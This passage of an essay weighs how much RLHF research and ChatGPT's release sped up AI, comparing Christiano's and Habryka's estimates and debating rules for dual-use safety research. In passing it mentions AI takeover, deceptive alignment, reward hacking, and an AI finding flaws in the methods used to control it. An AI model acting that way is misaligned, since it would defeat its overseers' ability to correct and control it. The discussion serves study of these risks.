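He later pointed out a mistake in this argument. Variances add up to 100%, but effects do not have to. Suppose investment depends on 100 independent events, each of which can push it up or down by $10 billion. Some pushes cancel out, so the typical swing in the total is much less than $1,000 billion. For independent events it is the squares that add. In billions of dollars,

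$$100 \times 10^2 = 10{,}000 = 100^2$$

and the typical swing is $100 billion. All 100 events can have a $10 billion effect without any contradiction.

Another commenter gave the simpler example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company alone. Each founder's effect is then the company's entire impact, so their separate effects add up to twice that impact. RLHF and the free website could likewise both have been necessary to ChatGPT.

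Habryka then explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total investment in AI in 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2% to 5%. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he was probably happy to agree. A third commenter thought the large companies were investing closer to $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would bring the total to $150 billion and ChatGPT's share to about 7%.

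Later figures suggest that Habryka's guesses were reasonable. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment in AI at about $96 billion for 2023, very close to his guess for start-ups. Within that total, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT could easily account for $10 billion of that rise. But total private investment in AI fell slightly, so much of the money may have moved from other kinds of AI.

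In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If ChatGPT caused even a small part of this spending boom, an estimate of $10 billion is much too low. If the boom was coming anyway, ChatGPT only started it sooner, and it makes more sense to ask how much sooner. Christiano himself had suggested discussing how many dollars had moved how far forward in time.

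### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If investment grows by a factor *g* each year, a lasting rise of a fraction *x* means that it reaches every later level sooner by

$$\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

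If investment doubles every year, a 2% rise means it reaches a given level 10 days sooner, and a 5% rise means 26 days sooner. The effect on AI progress should be smaller, because progress also depends on things that money can't necessarily speed up, such as new ideas and experienced researchers.

Christiano estimated that, overall, powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, mainly because he expected the new money to go much more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. He guessed that this made each dollar 3–5 times as harmful, but stressed that he was very uncertain. A 2–5% rise in investment then has the effect of a 6–25% rise, and the same formula gives about 4–17 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and for the initial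 investment attracting more.

GPT-4's release date gives a rough upper limit on how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have discovered how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the boom had started then instead, powerful AI would probably have been delayed by less than those 15 weeks. Habryka's highest figure is therefore difficult to reach unless ChatGPT also made the boom bigger. The limit doesn't apply to the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4 as well.

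### One release, one method, one person

Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote about his own influence, partly in response to Habryka and the writer Michael Nielsen. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

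A few days sounds much smaller than Habryka's 8–16 weeks, but the estimates answer different questions.

| Estimate by | What would not have happened | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka, by implication | RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | At least 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano, in the footnote | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |

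The third row follows from Habryka's statement that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Estimating Christiano's personal effect would also require his share of the credit for RLHF and the time others would have needed to replace the work. If others would have needed only a few months, most of those weeks would not count toward his effect. The footnote also covers Christiano's part in training early language models, which he considered a better argument against his impact than RLHF.

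In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modelled this as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, and its strong competitors did not stop. OpenAI had fewer rivals in 2022, so a delay there might have mattered more. Even so, a late product at one company would probably not have held back powerful AI by 8–16 weeks unless Google, Microsoft and their investors had also waited.

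## Can safety research be worth doing if it speeds up AI?

People could agree on how much RLHF sped up progress toward powerful AI and still disagree about whether the work was a mistake, because that also depends on what the work achieved and how much the lost time was worth. Christiano's critics and defenders disagree about both, and several writers have used his case to propose rules for judging safety research in general.

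### Neutral or harmful?

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed the technique without help from alignment researchers, and did harm if they would not have, because it gave them a way to make AI more profitable.

Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. He said that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would not have hastened general AI either, since somebody else would have done it. He also argued that even if the work did cause harm, people would still have to weigh that harm against the good. He wrote that most things have some negative effects, and gave the forum they were arguing on as an example.

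Christiano's point about timing also applies to the harm. If an early start on RLHF helped alignment researchers, it may also have helped companies sell AI sooner. Habryka complained that people defending RLHF work in earlier arguments had not relied on the claim that others would do it anyway, because they also said it might well not happen without them.

Still, if researchers can use a method before companies can make money from it, the harm from developing it can be more likely than the benefit to happen anyway. Suppose a safety team develops a method three years before anyone else would, and the method has no commercial value for the first two. Researchers gain three years with it and companies gain one. If rivals would have invented it as soon as it was worth money, researchers gain two years and companies gain nothing. But if researchers mainly want it as a component of a later method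 that needs models four years away, the early start gains them very little, and companies may still get their extra year.

In 2017 no language model was good enough for RLHF to turn it into a popular product, so early RLHF experiments gave researchers several years of experience with little commercial effect. But debate and similar methods needed much larger models than Christiano had expected, so alignment researchers got less from the early start than he had hoped. Rivals were also slow to copy RLHF even after OpenAI published it, so OpenAI probably got a commercial head start.

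Christiano also argued that safety researchers should normally account for a small part of AI progress, because they are a small fraction of the people in AI and are not trying to speed it up. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, explained why this may underestimate their effect. Perhaps 300,000 people worked on AI and 300 on alignment, but the 300,000 were spread across many subjects. A major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust to unusual inputs, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that subfield. Most of those papers dealt with present-day products, and Steiner guessed that someone working on robustness for much more powerful systems had only about ten effective competitors. His guess is rough, but it shows why safety researchers should be compared with the people working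 on the same problem rather than with the whole industry.

### Which weeks disappear?

Christiano thought that avoiding RLHF was a poor way to slow AI down. He compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. He wrote that this might make sense for someone who wants lower taxes, but probably would not help someone who wants taxes to do less damage. The comparison supports his view if there will be about as much AI either way, since clumsier AI would then be worse. But critics who think the danger grows with the money and effort going into AI are like the people who want lower taxes.

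Christiano's main argument was about overhang, the unused potential for progress that builds up during a delay. If AI seems less capable than it is, people will underestimate it for longer and then react more abruptly. Spending that has been delayed can also catch up quickly. Christiano said he would much rather have the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If nobody could raise more than $100 billion for a single training run, developers could follow a $1 billion system with one that cost a hundred times as much, but could follow a $10 billion system with one that cost only ten times as much.

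Christiano also believed that people will do most of the useful safety work once AI systems are close to being dangerous, because they can then study real examples of reward hacking and deceptive alignment. Losing a week early on therefore matters less than losing one later. In a later footnote, he applied this argument to ChatGPT. If the public notices AI a week earlier and everything afterwards also happens a week earlier, the lost week comes from the years before the public noticed, when few people were working to reduce the risk.

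Habryka's account of an arms race between Google and Microsoft suggests otherwise. If ChatGPT also attracted more money and competitors, it shortened the period after the public noticed AI, when safety research is most productive by Christiano's own reasoning. With 300 alignment researchers, each lost week is nearly six years of one person's work, and with 3,000 it is nearly sixty.

More competitors also make it harder to stop. A company can pause after an alarming test result if it has a long lead, but if several rivals are close behind, pausing may only let them overtake it. The overhang argument does not address this, because it concerns the speed of progress, not the number of companies racing. Christiano's better answer is that GPT-4 would have started the race a few months later anyway.

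Overhang is also a weaker objection to this kind of delay than to a ban on training large models. An overhang builds up only if chips, data and ideas keep accumulating, and companies that earn less from AI will buy fewer chips. In an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano made a similar point about a general pause. He thought Nvidia probably could not keep expanding production without demand from AI developers, but said a pause would do more harm than good if hardware did keep growing.

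Patel also asked whether RLHF had been worth the billions of dollars that ChatGPT drew into AI. Christiano guessed, but was not sure, that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance. He thought it had done much less harm than a general speed-up of AI would, because governments had started to prepare. He estimated that if AI slowed by a year now, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay, leaving four to six months. He said that a pause had become worth having, though it would have been worth less two years earlier, when fewer people would have used the time.

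He did not regret the alignment work. He thought such research would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by anywhere near a year. He also said that if the only reason to want slower AI were to give alignment research more time, then alignment research could never do net harm. This is true of the field as a whole, but a single project can still do net harm. Given the numbers above, one example is a project that saves other researchers one year of work in total but takes a week from each of them.

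Christiano had already extended his argument beyond RLHF in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published in July 2023. He argued that telling people what existing models can and cannot do reduces risk significantly, even if it attracts investment. His argument also covered details of how to build AI agents that might slightly improve on the state of the art, when those details were hard to separate from test results. One commenter agreed that sharing such information was good overall but disputed that better agents would help safety. The commenter expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, and doubted that agents would work through simple steps that people can follow. Developers have since moved a long way towards large-scale reinforcement learning, so this doubt looks reasonable. It does not undermine the case for publishing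 test results, because people need those results whether or not agents are easy to follow.

### Nielsen's criticism

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", an objection that depends less on estimating the speedup in weeks. He thought AI would still be a minor newspaper story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He admired Christiano's post for its integrity but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems.

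Nielsen described an "alignment dilemma": researchers learn fastest from practical work on real systems, and such work may be the only way to make AI safe, but it may also speed up a disaster it has little chance of preventing. He said he was torn, and he did not conclude that people should stop this work.

Two years later, Nielsen (2025) was more critical, arguing in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it provides, whether or not people control it. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. One developer's aligned system may refuse to help with this, but others can build systems that will. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more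 helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents.

In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen argued that RLHF helped start a race to superintelligence by making ChatGPT polite enough to be a huge success. He thinks people who equate controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it are committing an "AI control fallacy", like a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics, notices that his arms are weak, and trains nothing else. Companies will pay for alignment anyway because their customers want it, so Nielsen advises people to work on safety that the market does not supply, such as governance. He suggests they ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society.

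*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, supports his concern about who uses these techniques. It matches current alignment methods with possible and actual uses for censorship and manipulation. This is evidence about misuse and doesn't settle whether alignment work makes AI arrive sooner.

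Nielsen's claim about the market has the same difficulty as the commenter's dilemma. If companies will get all the alignment work they want regardless of what any one person does, then one more alignment researcher adds little to either safety or acceleration. The career would waste talent but do little harm. Yet Nielsen also fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. That could only be true if their work was hard to replace. Early RLHF may have been, but there was no market demand for it in 2017. Companies also have the most reason to pay for fixing faults that customers notice, and much of the work Christiano recommended in 2023 concerns faults that customers cannot see.

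Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised another objection, that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of making it safe, and a part that already gets plenty of effort. He thought alignment work had probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that any single system would dominate, but he admitted that the issue was very complicated.

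Christiano partly agreed. He told Patel that alignment techniques are useful to almost anyone, including authoritarian governments, which now need many people to cooperate but might one day need only AI. He said alignment work can easily do net harm if AI is bad on balance even apart from the risk of takeover. But he thought takeover was a serious enough threat that leaving AI unreliable would be one of the most dangerous ways to limit its other harms. He would restrict computing power or powerful models first.

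That is sensible advice for a government, but an individual researcher cannot restrict computing power. If nobody else restricts it, Nielsen's worry about power remains, and the researcher must judge whether takeover or misuse is the greater danger. People who mainly fear takeover have good reason to accept some acceleration in return for better alignment, but that trade looks much worse to someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient AI.

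### Rules for deciding in advance

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to judge projects before their effects are known. Researchers should measure how much a method improves some aspect of safety, then check whether it also improves general abilities, such as playing Atari games or recognising images. A good project improves safety by more than it would have improved anyway as AI became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika said the most cautious researchers should avoid improving general abilities at all. They gave learning from users' preferences as an example of safety work that can fail this test, because "users prefer smarter models". They also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance AI in order to study future problems, because many neglected problems can be studied without such advances and other people will supply the better models.

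RLHF would have scored well on their measures in 2017. Its mixed Atari results showed no general gain in ability, but it let people train a system towards a goal that nobody had written down, so researchers following the rule would have gone ahead. In 2020 they would have decided differently, because RLHF had by then greatly improved summarization, a task that companies care about. Shlegeris made a similar distinction in 2022 between the early papers and further work.

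Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might hasten the risks. They also tick boxes if, for example, the work helps models follow clear instructions or be more helpful. RLHF researchers might have ticked these boxes even in 2017, at least if they had been thinking about language models.

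In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) filled in the questionnaire for a simpler alternative to RLHF. Their method has a model write 16 replies to a prompt, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to imitate it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It was much more stable than their version of RLHF. Across a range of settings, 85% of SuperHF runs raised the reward model's score, compared with 15% of RLHF runs.

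On the form, Mukobi and colleagues reported no significant change in capabilities and a significant improvement in safety. Their detailed results are more mixed, with SuperHF scoring higher than RLHF on a test of judgements about virtue (55.5% against 40.6%) but slightly lower on one of harmlessness (46.9% against 47.5%). Asked how the work might hasten the risks, they answered that an easier method could make chatbots more usable, create more hype and speed up investment.

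The charge against RLHF is that it speeds up AI by making models easier to sell. The researchers identified this concern through a written question, without any measurement. Their benchmark scores could not have revealed it, because a method can make a model much easier to sell without changing its test scores. But they could not determine from the question alone how large the effect would be or whether they should stop.

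Steiner would ask whether other people will want to use the research, and what they could use it for apart from alignment. He called RLHF the "poster child" of work that others want, but noted that they mostly want it for its intended purpose. He worried less about research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that creates entirely new abilities before anyone knows how to make them safe. He advised against both doing nothing and never holding back. He thought newcomers from machine learning mostly needed more caution, while LessWrong readers needed less.

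Researchers are still arguing about this. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post, criticises proposals to make AI better at skills such as philosophy so that it can help with alignment, warning that these skills may also speed up AI research. In the discussion of the post, someone also warned that companies might use a technique developed for one narrow skill to train many others, roughly as happened with RLHF. A defender of the proposals replied that companies already work so hard on general abilities that outsiders can add little. They worried more about skills that companies are not trying to train but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the methods people use to control it.

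A further problem for any rule that relies on judgement came up when a commenter compared some of Christiano's proposed experiments to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A leak could cause the outbreak they hope to prevent. Christiano replied that many AI experiments carry no such risk, since a weak model that outwits a deliberately weak overseer cannot take over anything. He accepted that some experiments are riskier, such as training a model on tasks close to dangerous ones to see how near it is to being a threat, and said researchers should weigh their risks against their benefits. The comparison fits RLHF less well because its side effects came from people using it as intended, not from an accident.

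But Christiano conceded that researchers probably underestimate the risks of their own work, because they are attached to it and because the least worried people are the most likely to do it. He thought outside oversight was reasonable for this reason.

In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), Cotra described two funding programmes that Open Philanthropy planned for measuring what language models can do. She expected them to speed up AI but thought the benefits would be greater. To avoid acting on an unusually optimistic opinion, she asked 47 experienced people in the field for their views. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if the other 17 had all been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

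Cotra chose the respondents, and her email gave her own view before asking for theirs. She is also married to one of them, Christiano, which she disclosed. But the respondents included sceptics. Habryka leaned positive as long as the money went to small projects, but thought it would be bad to fund something like a $5 million training run. Nate Soares had no idea whether the programmes would help, and feared that the tests would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad results.

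Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, went ahead with the programmes. It reports in *Capability evaluations are not on track* that developers or testers have since used several of the benchmarks it funded to examine frontier models before release. The programmes therefore delivered part of the benefit Cotra expected, though this does not show how much they sped up AI.
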